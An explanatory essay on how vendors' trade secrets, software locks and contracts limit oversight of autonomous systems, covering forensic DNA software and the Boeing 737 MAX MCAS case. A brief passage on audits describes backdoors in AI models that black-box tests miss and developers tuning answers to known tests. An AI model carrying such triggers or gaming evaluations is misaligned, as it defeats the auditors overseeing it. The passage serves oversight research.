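# Vendor intellectual property and the oversight of proprietary autonomous systems

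## What vendors keep secret and what overseers need to know

Proprietary autonomous systems are machines and programs that act with little or no human direction and whose inner workings belong to the company that supplies them. Examples include the flight-control software in an airliner, the onboard computer that decides whether a train may move, and the trained model that screens job applicants. Somebody other than the supplier has to answer for what each system does, often with no right to look inside it. Engineers, lawyers and regulators disagree about how much harm this causes and how much of that harm, if any, comes from commercial secrecy.

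The control logic of a proprietary autonomous system is the software, settings or trained model that decides what the system does. The vendor is the company that supplies the system and holds the rights to its control logic. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and is responsible for its use, such as a pilot, an airline, a railway or an army. Oversight is the work that operators, regulators, investigators and auditors do to keep the system's behaviour within acceptable bounds. Overriding the system means stopping, correcting or replacing one of its actions while it is running.

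### Four tasks of oversight

Oversight starts before anyone relies on the system, when operators and regulators have to learn what it does and where it stops being safe. Once it is running, someone has to monitor it and override it if it goes wrong. After a failure, investigators have to work out what happened.

Each task calls for different information. A functional description explains what the system does, what triggers each action, and how to switch it off. Limits of use are the conditions for which the vendor designed and tested the system. Logs record what the system sensed and did. Test results show how it behaved in trials. Source code is the program as its programmers wrote it, and weights are the numbers, set during training, that a machine-learning model uses to produce its outputs.

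| Task | Functional description | Limits of use | Logs | Test results | Source code or weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the system beforehand | Essential | Essential | Useful, from earlier use | Essential | Sometimes, for a certifying regulator |
| Monitoring it | Essential | Essential | Essential, in real time | Useful as a baseline | Rarely |
| Overriding it | Essential, including how to disengage | Essential | Useful, as a live display | Useful | Only to change the logic itself |
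| Investigating afterwards | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential | Often |

These judgements are rough and may differ for a particular system. The right-hand column lists what vendors guard most closely, and overseers can mostly do without it for three of the four tasks. Source code is no use to a pilot with seconds to act, though an investigator with a year to study a wrecked aircraft may well need it.

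A vendor could therefore, in principle, give operators most of what they need without disclosing its code. But under trade secret law, a functional description can be a trade secret just as source code can.

### Trade secrets

Dubey (2026) notes in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* that a trade secret, unlike a patent, needs no registration, has no expiry date, and is not examined by any public authority. A vendor gets the protection by taking suitable steps to keep the information secret.

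Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), almost any business, technical or engineering information can qualify as a trade secret, including methods, procedures, programs and codes. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets much the same test. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible in the circles that normally deal with it, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it so. Dubey explains that a combination of well-known parts can qualify, so a control program assembled from textbook components may still be a trade secret.

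The "reasonable steps" condition gives vendors a reason to withhold information even from customers, since a company that hands out design documents with no confidentiality clause risks losing its protection. But the law requires only relative secrecy, meaning that a limited circle of people can know the information and it still counts as secret. A vendor can therefore keep its trade secret after showing its control logic to a regulator or auditor who has promised confidentiality. A vendor that refuses such an inspection because it would destroy the secret has a weak legal argument. The practical risk of a leak is a better argument, because a court cannot make leaked information secret again.

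Trade secret law also lets outsiders learn a good deal about what vendors keep secret. Reverse engineering means working out how a product functions by studying it, without the vendor's documents. US law expressly excludes this from the "improper means" of getting a secret. The European Union likewise allows anyone who lawfully has a product to observe, study, disassemble or test it, unless that person is under a valid duty not to. Its directive does not affect laws that require companies to disclose secrets to the authorities or the public in the public interest. A vendor's claim also fails against someone who revealed wrongdoing to protect the general public interest.

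### Copyright and software locks

Copyright protects the text of a program but not the ideas behind it, so anyone may write a different program that does the same job. But overseers still have trouble examining the vendor's own program, because vendors usually ship only object code. Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, and a compiler turns it into object code, which runs on the machine but is very hard for people to read. Decompiling object code, or turning it back into something like source code, requires copying and translating the program, and copyright reserves both acts to its holder.

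SELOR, the public body that selects civil servants in Belgium, had operating problems with applications from its supplier, Top System, and the two could not agree on a fix. SELOR decompiled part of the supplier's program to disable a defective function, and Top System sued. In *Top System v Belgium* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program as far as necessary to correct errors, even if the correction means disabling a function. The purchaser must respect any conditions in the contract. According to the law firm Wiggin, those conditions may regulate how the purchaser decompiles but may not ban error correction, and the purchaser may not use the decompiled code for any other purpose.

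That comes close to a right to override a faulty function by repairing it. The ruling less clearly covers a function that works as the vendor intended but that the operator wants to turn off. The EU software rules in the case also let a licensed user observe, study and test a program while running it, and void any contract term to the contrary.

Section 1201 of the U.S. copyright statute, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, also forbids anyone to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Circumventing a measure means decrypting, bypassing, removing or deactivating it without the copyright owner's authority. Since software is a copyrighted work, a password or an encrypted chip in a machine can be such a measure, and the machine's buyer may break the law by getting past it.

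The permanent exceptions are narrow. A lawful user may break a lock to make another program work with the locked one, if that is the sole purpose. Security testing is lawful with permission from the computer's owner or operator, which helps operators, but it must concern a security flaw. A railway investigating why its brakes respond late may not qualify. The ban does not apply to lawfully authorised investigations by federal, state or local government, or by their contractors, so the locks restrict operators and independent researchers far more than they restrict accident investigators.

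Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions to the ban. Those who want one must show that the ban will more likely than not harm lawful uses over the next three years (Federal Register, 2024). In the 2024 round, the Copyright Office turned down a request to exempt "trustworthiness" research on AI systems (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). In the current round, the Office received 43 renewal petitions and on October 28, 2026 proposed to renew every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Opponents objected to renewing that exemption, and the Office will now take new evidence on it.

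Even when a petition succeeds, an owner may have permission to break a lock but nowhere lawful to buy a tool for doing so. The statute separately bans the sale of such tools, and a temporary exemption is no defence to that ban.

### Contracts and data rights

A licence can forbid studying a product even where trade secret law permits it. The European Union treats reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product as legitimate "except when otherwise contractually agreed", though other laws can limit such terms, as the software rules do. A non-disclosure agreement restricts people who already have the information. An engineer at an airline or a hospital who has seen the vendor's documents may understand a fault but be barred from describing it to a colleague at another firm. In both the US and the EU, disclosure in breach of such an agreement can be misuse of a trade secret as well as a breach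 of contract.

Technical data rights are the contractual and statutory rights that determine what a buyer may do with a product's designs, software and documents. They matter most in government purchasing. In US defence contracts, they depend largely on who paid for development. The government generally gets unlimited rights in what it funded alone, much narrower rights in what the vendor developed at its own expense, and rights for government purposes where both paid. It also normally gets unlimited rights in manuals and other data for operation, maintenance, installation and training, whoever paid, except for detailed manufacturing data. But a right to use data does little good unless the contract requires the vendor to deliver it, as armed forces have found.

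### Information that regulators hold

Sometimes the regulator has the information but has trouble passing it on. Confidential business information is material that a company gives to a regulator on the understanding that the regulator will not publish it. Vendors hand over more under this arrangement because they trust the recipient, but an operator, a researcher or an injured person may know far less than the agency that approved the product.

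*Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) traces how strong trade secret protection has become in the United States. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled on an attempt by the chemical company Monsanto to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from disclosing safety data on its pesticides. The Court recognised trade secrets as property under the Constitution, so a government that improperly reveals them may owe compensation. It also held that a company has little basis for claiming its property was taken if it submitted the data in return for permission to sell, knowing the terms of disclosure. On that reasoning, a regulator that wants to publish data should set the terms before the vendor files anything. According to Kilic, later courts interpreted the decision in companies' favour. In 2002 a federal appeals court sided with the tobacco company Philip Morris against a Massachusetts law on the disclosure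 of cigarette additives.

Claims of confidentiality are also easy to make. Kilic cites figures from Texas, where fracking companies invoked trade secret or proprietary protection 10,120 times in reports on 12,140 fracking operations between April 2011 and December 2012. The count doesn't show how many of these claims protected valuable formulas and how many were made routinely, but it suggests that a vendor calling something a trade secret is poor evidence that it is one.

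Due process can also limit secrecy. In 2023 a US appeals court ruled that due process required customs officials to give a pencil importer the confidential information they had withheld while accusing it of evading duties. The court said a protective order could stop the information from going further. The case did not involve automation, but the same reasoning could help someone who contests a government decision made by a vendor's software.

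### How secrecy blocks an override

Operators may not know that a function exists. Boeing, for example, left one flight-control function out of the pilots' manual for the 737 MAX. Operators who have never heard of a function will not look for a way to turn it off, and they may mistake its actions for some other fault. The vendor could fix this with a passage in the manual and some training, without revealing any of its code.

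An operator may know about a function but have no documented way to disengage it. The procedure may be in a service manual that only the vendor's technicians have, or switching off the function may disable two others that nobody has identified to the operator. The operator then has to improvise, for example by cutting the power. In this case the operator needs a written procedure and a working control, but does not need the source code.

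In the last case, the operator knows what to change but a lock or a licence prevents it. SELOR faced a legal version of this problem, and Polish railways faced a technical one when trains would not start after independent workshops had serviced them. A lock usually matters in the days after an emergency rather than during it, when the operator wants to stop the function from acting again but must either run the system as it is or park it. More documentation does not help, because the operator needs a key and permission to use it.

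Many failed overrides have nothing to do with secrecy. Operators may know about the function and have the switch in front of them, but be too slow or too busy, or not have enough control to override the machine. Blaming vendor secrecy for a failure requires showing that the missing information would have changed what the operators did.

### Secrecy and other kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in algorithms. Companies and institutions conceal some systems on purpose. Other systems are opaque to most people because reading and writing code is a specialist skill. And some machine-learning models are opaque even to specialists with full access, because they combine so many inputs and learned values that no one can follow the full reasoning.

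Disclosure solves only the problem of deliberate secrecy. A town council that receives a vendor's source code still needs someone who can read it, and a company that publishes all the weights of a large model has not explained why the model gave a particular answer. Real cases often mix secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity. Kilic describes an Idaho program that set budgets for disabled people's home care and that officials had refused to explain, citing trade secrets. It turned out to be a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet with formulas in hidden cells. It was simple enough for people to understand, but the civil liberties lawyers who obtained it still needed three experts and more than $40,000 to analyze it.

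Deliberate secrecy also has several motives besides protecting intellectual property. A vendor may withhold information to spare its customers the cost of retraining, to keep repair work for itself, to hide a defect, or to keep attackers from learning how the system is built. These motives look the same to an outsider, but they matter when choosing a remedy, because changing trade secret law does little about a vendor that never relied on it.

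### Degrees of access

Black-box access is permission only to give a system inputs and see its outputs. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors of AI systems should have at least this much access, partly because it doesn't expose the vendor's proprietary code. They concede that this access cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether the developers followed good practice.

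White-box access is permission to inspect a system's internals, such as its source code, weights or activations (the values a model computes on the way to an answer). An inspector with this access can see what the vendor keeps secret from others, but may still lack the time or the science to understand it. Cen and Alur use the term gray-box access for partial access, for example to the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs.

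A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The vendor or the operator usually writes it, and a regulator or an independent assessor checks it for flaws. A reviewer can check the argument without seeing the control logic, but then has to take on trust any evidence the vendor withholds.

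## Theories of why secrecy persists and what outside testing can reveal

Vendors give two main reasons for keeping their control logic secret. They say that they could not otherwise recover the cost of developing it, and that outsiders can judge a product well enough by testing it. Lawyers have challenged the claim about costs, mostly with evidence from forensic software. The claim about testing can be checked partly by arithmetic, and it fails for rare faults and for functions triggered only under particular conditions.

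### The case for secrecy

Control logic costs much more to develop than to copy. A rival that gets hold of a finished program can skip the failed designs, the trials and the years of salaries, and then undercut the company that paid for them. A company that expects this may never develop the product. A Pennsylvania appeals court accepted this argument in a 2012 murder case. Prosecutors had relied on TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, and the defence did not get its source code. The court reasoned that nobody could market the program if it were available for free.

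The US Supreme Court offered a different justification in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974). The Court said that without legal protection for trade secrets, companies would spend more on guarding them, and the expense would hurt small companies most. By the same logic, legal protection should make a vendor more willing to show its secrets to selected outsiders, since it can sue anyone who leaks them.

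The economist Kenneth Arrow described another difficulty in 1962. Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay for it. Because of Arrow's paradox, a company offering a braking algorithm to a train manufacturer will not show the code during negotiations without a signed confidentiality agreement. The paradox has less force when the vendor sells a working machine, because an airline that read the code of its flight computers would still have to buy the computers.

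Publishing control logic can also defeat its purpose. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) give the example of tax authorities that look for signs of evasion in returns. Evaders who knew the signs would avoid them. Lenders and insurers have a similar problem because they score applicants on proxies for risk, such as credit history, which people can sometimes improve without becoming less risky. Attackers could also search published code for weaknesses. Katyal (2019) recounts in *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy* that critics raised this danger in 2017, when New York's city council considered making agencies publish the source code of their automated systems. The council set up a task force instead.

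These concerns about gaming and attack do not depend on intellectual property. A tax agency with nothing to sell has the same reason to hide its audit rules. The concerns also vary by system, since someone might try to attack a train's brake controller but nobody tries to game it.

Katyal argues that vendors choose secrecy because it is the safest legal option. A patent gives its holder exclusive rights only in return for publishing the invention. Patent and copyright protection for software have expanded and shrunk, so a developer cannot be sure what either will cover. Trade secrecy carries less risk, and the law lets developers combine it with the other two. If Katyal is right, a vendor's secrecy is poor evidence that the product could not have existed without secrecy. Her proposed reforms include controlled disclosure in lawsuits and changes to public purchasing contracts. In *Private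 Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, she turns to company codes of conduct, impact statements and whistleblower protection because she sees legislators as reluctant to act.

### Forensic software as a test case

Siems, Strandburg and Vincent (2022), in *Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology*, tested the investment argument on the market for programs like TrueAllele. These programs analyze a sample that mixes several people's DNA and calculate how much more probable the DNA result would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if not. TrueAllele and a competitor, STRmix, dominate the US market. Crime laboratories buy these programs to use in court, and Siems and colleagues argue that the need for admissible evidence protects an established vendor even if everyone can read its code.

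If a court published TrueAllele's source code, a rival that wanted to copy it would still have to rewrite much of it, because copyright forbids pasting the code. The rival would also learn less than it might hope, because courts and scientific journals already expect vendors to publish the underlying method, and only the code, parameter settings and similar details remain secret. It would then need its own validation studies, which often require samples or data from crime laboratories that have little reason to help a newcomer.

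A new vendor also has to persuade laboratories to retrain their staff and to defend an unfamiliar product in court. When Cuyahoga County in Ohio decided to buy TrueAllele in 2015, its meeting agenda described it as a "great advantage" that the program had already been through admissibility hearings in six states, including Ohio, so the laboratory could skip one. Judges also cite each other's rulings, so an established product becomes easier to admit each time.

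Several open-source programs do the same job, which suggests that the code is not very expensive to write. Yet laboratories hardly use them. Colorado is the only state that relied on one substantially, and it later adopted STRmix as well. This is good evidence that secret code is not what keeps rivals out. It is weaker evidence about how investors would respond to compulsory disclosure, because Siems and colleagues had no market with such a rule to compare.

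Secrecy claims also arise where the investment argument hardly applies. New York City's medical examiner developed a DNA program called FST in house and still invoked "property rights" when a federal judge ordered it to hand over the code in 2016. The judge questioned why a public laboratory would need a protective order. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, quoted in *Rebecca Wexler on IP in Criminal* (2017), calls private vendors' innovation argument "tenuous at best" when secrecy keeps information from criminal defendants, who are unlikely to compete with the vendor. Pilots and train drivers are also unlikely to compete with vendors, but a manual given to thousands of them will probably reach a rival.

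The forensic findings apply only partly to aircraft, trains and AI models. Safety certification protects an aircraft supplier much as admissibility protects TrueAllele's vendor, since a rival that copied flight-control code would still have to get it approved. But Siems and colleagues concede that disclosure might deter investment in some products that also sell in ordinary commercial markets, where a copyist can keep its own code secret and hide the copying. They would address this with protective orders. Trained models are probably the hardest case, because anyone who copies the weights has the working core of the product and little to rewrite. The investment argument is therefore much stronger against publishing a model's weights than against telling an operator how to disengage a function.

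### Why competition does not force disclosure

If vendors do not always need secrecy, one might expect competition to eliminate it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why vendors with good products should disclose their quality even if no law requires it.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each vendor knows its own quality, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If nobody discloses, buyers pay the average, 50, so every vendor above 50 gains by disclosing. The vendors still silent now average 25, so those above 25 gain by disclosing too. This continues until only the worst vendor has nothing to gain, and buyers can take silence as a sign of the lowest quality.

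Now suppose that disclosure costs 10, whether in paperwork or in profits lost to copying. Call *t* the quality at which a vendor earns the same whether it discloses or stays silent. If it discloses, it earns *t* − 10. If it stays silent, buyers cannot tell it apart from the vendors below it, so they pay the average of that group, *t*/2. Setting *t* − 10 equal to *t*/2 gives *t* = 20, so vendors above 20 disclose and those below stay silent.

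The threshold is twice the cost of disclosure, so at a cost of 50 it reaches 100 and no vendor discloses. Even a perfect vendor would keep only 50 after paying to disclose, and it can get the same amount by staying silent.

| Cost of disclosure | Vendors that stay silent | Average quality of silent vendors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the very worst | 0 |
| 10 | Those below 20 | 10 |
| 30 | Those below 60 | 30 |
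| 50 | All | 50 |

A regulator can use this model to interpret a vendor's refusal to disclose. It costs little to explain in a manual what a function does, so a vendor that won't do it is probably hiding something bad. Publishing source code may cost a great deal, so good vendors will refuse along with bad ones, and the refusal reveals little. The model also supports confidential inspection, which lowers the cost of disclosure by reducing the risk of copying. If the cost fell from 50 to 10, four-fifths of vendors would start disclosing.

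Several of the model's assumptions fail in practice. One is that buyers can check what vendors tell them. Siems and colleagues describe privately supplied forensic tools as likely "credence goods", meaning products whose quality buyers find hard to judge even after using them. A laboratory that analyses a crime-scene sample usually has no known correct answer to compare with the program's. If buyers cannot check, a vendor whose product has a quality of 40 can claim 90, and vendors gain nothing by telling the truth.

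Buyers also need alternatives. A railway that owns forty trains from one manufacturer cannot do much about that manufacturer's secrecy until it next buys trains. In the forensic market, states that started with TrueAllele have tended to stay with it, even though most later adopters chose STRmix.

Even buyers with alternatives may have different interests from the public. Police and prosecutors benefit directly from convictions but only indirectly, if at all, from avoiding wrongful ones, so crime laboratories face weak pressure to demand evidence of a program's errors. Buyers also can't draw conclusions from a vendor's silence unless they know there is something to disclose.

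Vendors may not know how good their own products are. Kroll and colleagues cite a radiation therapy machine that won approval based on its manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug let it give unsafe doses, which led to six accidents and three deaths.

### What outside testing can miss

Cybergenetics, the company behind TrueAllele, argues that overseers do not need source code because running a program on data establishes its reliability, and says that forensic companies let defence experts do this. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) reports that Google made a similar claim in 2021 while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, and calls the claim unsubstantiated. Testing measures common errors well but is much worse at finding rare ones.

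Suppose a tester runs a system *n* times, the trials are independent, and the system never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the *p* that makes this chance 5%. This is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

A thousand clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, and ten thousand cannot rule out 0.03%. For a system that makes a million decisions a day, 0.03% means 300 failures a day. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

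Faults that occur at random times present the same difficulty. A fault that occurs on average once in 100,000 hours has a chance of e<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 90%, of staying hidden through 10,000 hours of testing. A 95% chance of seeing it requires about 300,000 hours, or 34 years on a single machine. But a fleet of 1,000 machines that each run 3,000 hours a year will encounter it about 30 times a year. Operators are therefore likely to see rare faults before testers do, which makes access to logs from machines in service especially valuable.

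All these figures assume that the tests resemble real use. A function with a specific trigger breaks that assumption. Kroll and colleagues note that programs can change their behaviour according to the time, the files on the computer, the other programs running or the hardware. Suppose a train's software stops it from starting after a certain date, at a certain workshop, or when it detects a replaced part. A million trials that never meet the condition would not trigger the function. The formula would still give an upper bound of three in a million, but that bound would apply only to the conditions tested. The stranded Polish trains suggest that this problem arises in practice.

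A tester also cannot try every combination of inputs. Forty yes-or-no inputs have about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take about 35 years to test at a thousand per second.

Source code can greatly shorten the search. In ordinary software, a date trigger appears as a condition in the code. Unless the programmer has disguised it, a skilled reader may spot it, and the tester can then set the clock to that date. If the code shows that the program treats a class of inputs alike, one test can cover the class.

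AI models are harder to inspect because their weights contain no readable list of conditions. White-box access still lets auditors use the model's internal values to search for inputs that make it fail, or retrain it slightly to expose dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests do not reliably find backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. They also warn that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

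A published description of the method does not make up for the missing code either. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, point out that one method can produce many different systems, depending on how developers process the data and where they set thresholds. They also argue that one kind of access can sometimes replace another, so an investigator who cannot see a model's internals might learn as much from many queries, enough computing power and user logs. This seems plausible for errors that occur fairly often. If a system has a hidden trigger, extra queries help only if one of them activates it, though logs may record what happened if it was activated in service.

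### The argument against relying on source code

Kroll and colleagues accept that testing can never be complete, but they argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated process is fair.

Disclosing source code is insufficient partly because experts can miss flaws in it. The Heartbleed security flaw sat for two years in open-source code that anyone could read, and the leading commercial tools for finding such mistakes missed it. In machine learning, the source code shows how developers trained the model but not the rule it learned from the data. Publishing a program also does not prove that it produced a particular decision. For example, officials running a lottery could repeat the draw until a friend won, without changing the published code.

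Kroll and colleagues want designers to build systems that produce evidence of their own regularity. In their view, officials should apply the same rule to everyone and fix it before they know whom it will affect. An overseer should be able to reproduce each decision from the rule and the inputs, and nobody with an interest in the result should control any random choices.

Cryptography lets outsiders check much of this while the rule stays secret. Before making any decisions, a vendor can publish a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from its program. The string reveals nothing about the program, but the vendor cannot later pass off a different program as the original. A zero-knowledge proof can then show that the committed program produced a given decision, without revealing the program.

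Software verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property under all conditions. An engineer might prove that a brake command always takes priority over a throttle command. If the proof covers the whole program and its assumptions hold, it rules out rare faults and hidden triggers that would violate that property, which testing cannot do.

New York's FST shows both the value and the limits of these methods. The laboratory changed the program after validating it, did not tell the state oversight commission, and did not repeat the full validation. If the laboratory had published a commitment to the validated version, a court could have asked it to show that the program in use still matched, and the laboratory would have been unable to do so. But the court could not have learned from the mismatch whether the change was harmful. Siems and colleagues instead favour disclosing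 the code, because the change came to light only after a judge ordered the laboratory to release the code.

As Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, proof that a program followed its rule does not show that the rule is a good one. Methods for producing such proof also work best when designers include them from the start, so they offer little help with aircraft and trains already in service. They suit decisions about visas or tax audits better than decisions made in emergencies.

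Kroll and colleagues also reject the excuse that some models are too complex to explain. They treat the use of such a model as a design decision, since the developer could have chosen an interpretable one. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) goes further and argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. The point about design does not depend on that claim, and it gives buyers a reason to ask for an explainable system before signing a contract.

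## Accident investigations of withheld information

After a serious crash, investigators, legislators and courts can demand emails, test records and design documents that no customer would see. Their findings are the most detailed evidence of what a vendor knew about its control logic and whom it told. The best-documented case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed in less than five months, killing 346 people. Two road cases, involving a Cruise robotaxi and a Tesla on Autopilot, concern what vendors disclosed after a crash.

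### How MCAS worked

In 2011 Airbus was about to sell a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the 737. The 737 sits so close to the ground that engineers had to mount the new engines further forward and higher, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of its 18-month investigation.

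The move changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Engine thrust then tended to pitch the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires, pilots also felt the control column go slack when the force should have changed smoothly. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings but found that they did not solve the problem, so it turned to a new software function, which it called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

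MCAS operated automatically when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But as Boeing told airlines in a bulletin after the first crash, each movement could last up to 10 seconds, and another could begin 5 seconds after the pilot released the switches. A sensor stuck on a high reading would keep the cycle going. To end it, pilots had to flip two cutout switches that disconnected the stabilizer's motor, then turn a wheel by hand to adjust the stabilizer.

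The original version of MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.55 degrees and worked only at high altitude, according to the FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), a proposed rule that summarises the investigations. In March 2016, late in development, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended MCAS to low speeds and fairly low altitudes, but it did not redo its analysis of what would happen if the system failed.

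### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor that a mechanic had just installed. The sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but left out the stabilizer's movement and the use of the switches.

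The next morning another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times as the pilots struggled with it and several alarms. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, with 157 people on board. Its left sensor began giving false readings after a normal takeoff. Boeing had already sent airlines its bulletin, and Ethiopia's investigators found that the crew used the cutout switches. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel by hand. They restored electrical power to the stabilizer, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. According to the FAA, the false data had also disabled the autothrottle, which left the engines at takeoff power and made the aircraft harder to control.

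### What Boeing told pilots and the FAA

Most 737 MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. On March 30, 2016, hours after senior managers approved a stronger version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove all references to the system from the flight crew's operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed knew about MCAS but did not learn of its redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides on pilot training. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

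Minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting record a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing employees planned to describe it as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf agreed to the plan. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to such employees, and the House committee found four instances on the MAX programme in which they failed to represent the FAA's interests.

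In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing's hazard rating depended on the reaction time, and a slow pilot could not stop the aircraft from picking up too much speed. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four of its authorised employees knew of it, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, the airlines or the pilots. Boeing said the rules did not require it to share those documents.

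This was one pilot's result, so it does not show how long an average crew would take. The test also predates the 2016 redesign, so it did not test the version that crashed. But the result was a strong reason to run more tests with ordinary airline pilots and to tell the FAA that the four-second assumption might be wrong.

Boeing also knew that the "AOA Disagree" alert was inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. The alert should have warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. Boeing had certified it as standard equipment, but the software activated it only on aircraft with an optional display.

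Boeing tested that software in July 2015 but missed the fault. It found the fault in August 2017 and decided to postpone the fix until 2020, when it planned to introduce another version of the aircraft. Staff drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year later, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

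Boeing's own chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved the MCAS redesign but told congressional staff that he had not known it relied on one sensor, could activate repeatedly, or had produced the 10-second result. The FAA's offices also communicated poorly with each other about MCAS, and the House committee concluded that the agency had asked too few questions.

### Whether disclosure would have prevented the crashes

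The Denpasar flight is the best evidence that a simple explanation could have saved flight 610. The aircraft, the faulty sensor and the hidden function were the same on both flights, and the first crew survived after someone told them which switches to use. They did not need the source code or even the name of the function. Indonesia's investigators listed the lack of MCAS guidance in manuals and training among the factors that contributed to the crash. They also found that a working AOA Disagree alert could have helped mechanics identify the bad sensor. But Lion Air also missed a chance to inform the next crew, because its incomplete log entry did not explain how the previous crew had coped.

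The Ethiopian crash is weaker evidence that pilots needed better manuals. Although the bulletin did not name MCAS, it described the symptoms and the remedy, and the crew still could not recover. More training might have helped them act sooner, before the aircraft was going too fast. A better design would have helped more, so the information withheld from the FAA was at least as important as the information withheld from pilots.

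FAA rules require any failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Investigators concluded that Boeing should have classified an MCAS failure this way because the system relied on one sensor. A single sensor exposed to birds, weather and repair errors is very unlikely to fail that rarely. If FAA engineers had known the full power of MCAS and applied this standard, they would probably have objected to the design. After the crashes, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading.

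Intellectual property explains little of Boeing's concealment of MCAS. A paragraph about the system in a manual would have given Airbus little worth copying, and the House committee attributes the concealment to cost, schedule and training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million. In 2013 Boeing managers also rejected a backup airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

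Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, often in harsh language, but its main findings rest on Boeing's own documents. The FAA notes that other investigations also found Boeing's disclosures inadequate. In its statement at the time, Boeing did not contest the central account. According to Business Jet Traveler's *House Report Blasts Boeing, FAA for 737 Max Failures*, the company acknowledged "mistakes we have made" and pointed to a new safety organisation and more than 1,300 test flights of the revised aircraft.

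### The disclosure law of 2020

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Its disclosure duties now appear in the U.S. Code section titled *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates*. The FAA must require five kinds of safety information from companies that hold or seek approval for the design of a large airliner, and most of the five match something that went wrong on the MAX.

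| What manufacturers must disclose | What it would probably have covered on the 737 MAX |
|---|---|
| Design, functions and failure modes of any system that can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew | MCAS, including its use of one sensor |
| The same details for the autopilot and autothrottle, and how each shows pilots its current mode | The loss of the autothrottle after false sensor data |
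| Any failure or operating condition that the manufacturer expects to be hazardous or catastrophic | The 10-second simulator result |
| Poor handling that meets the rules only with the help of software | The handling problem that led Boeing to add MCAS |
| A safety assessment of these systems, and of others whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic | Boeing's MCAS assessment, which did not consider repeated activation |

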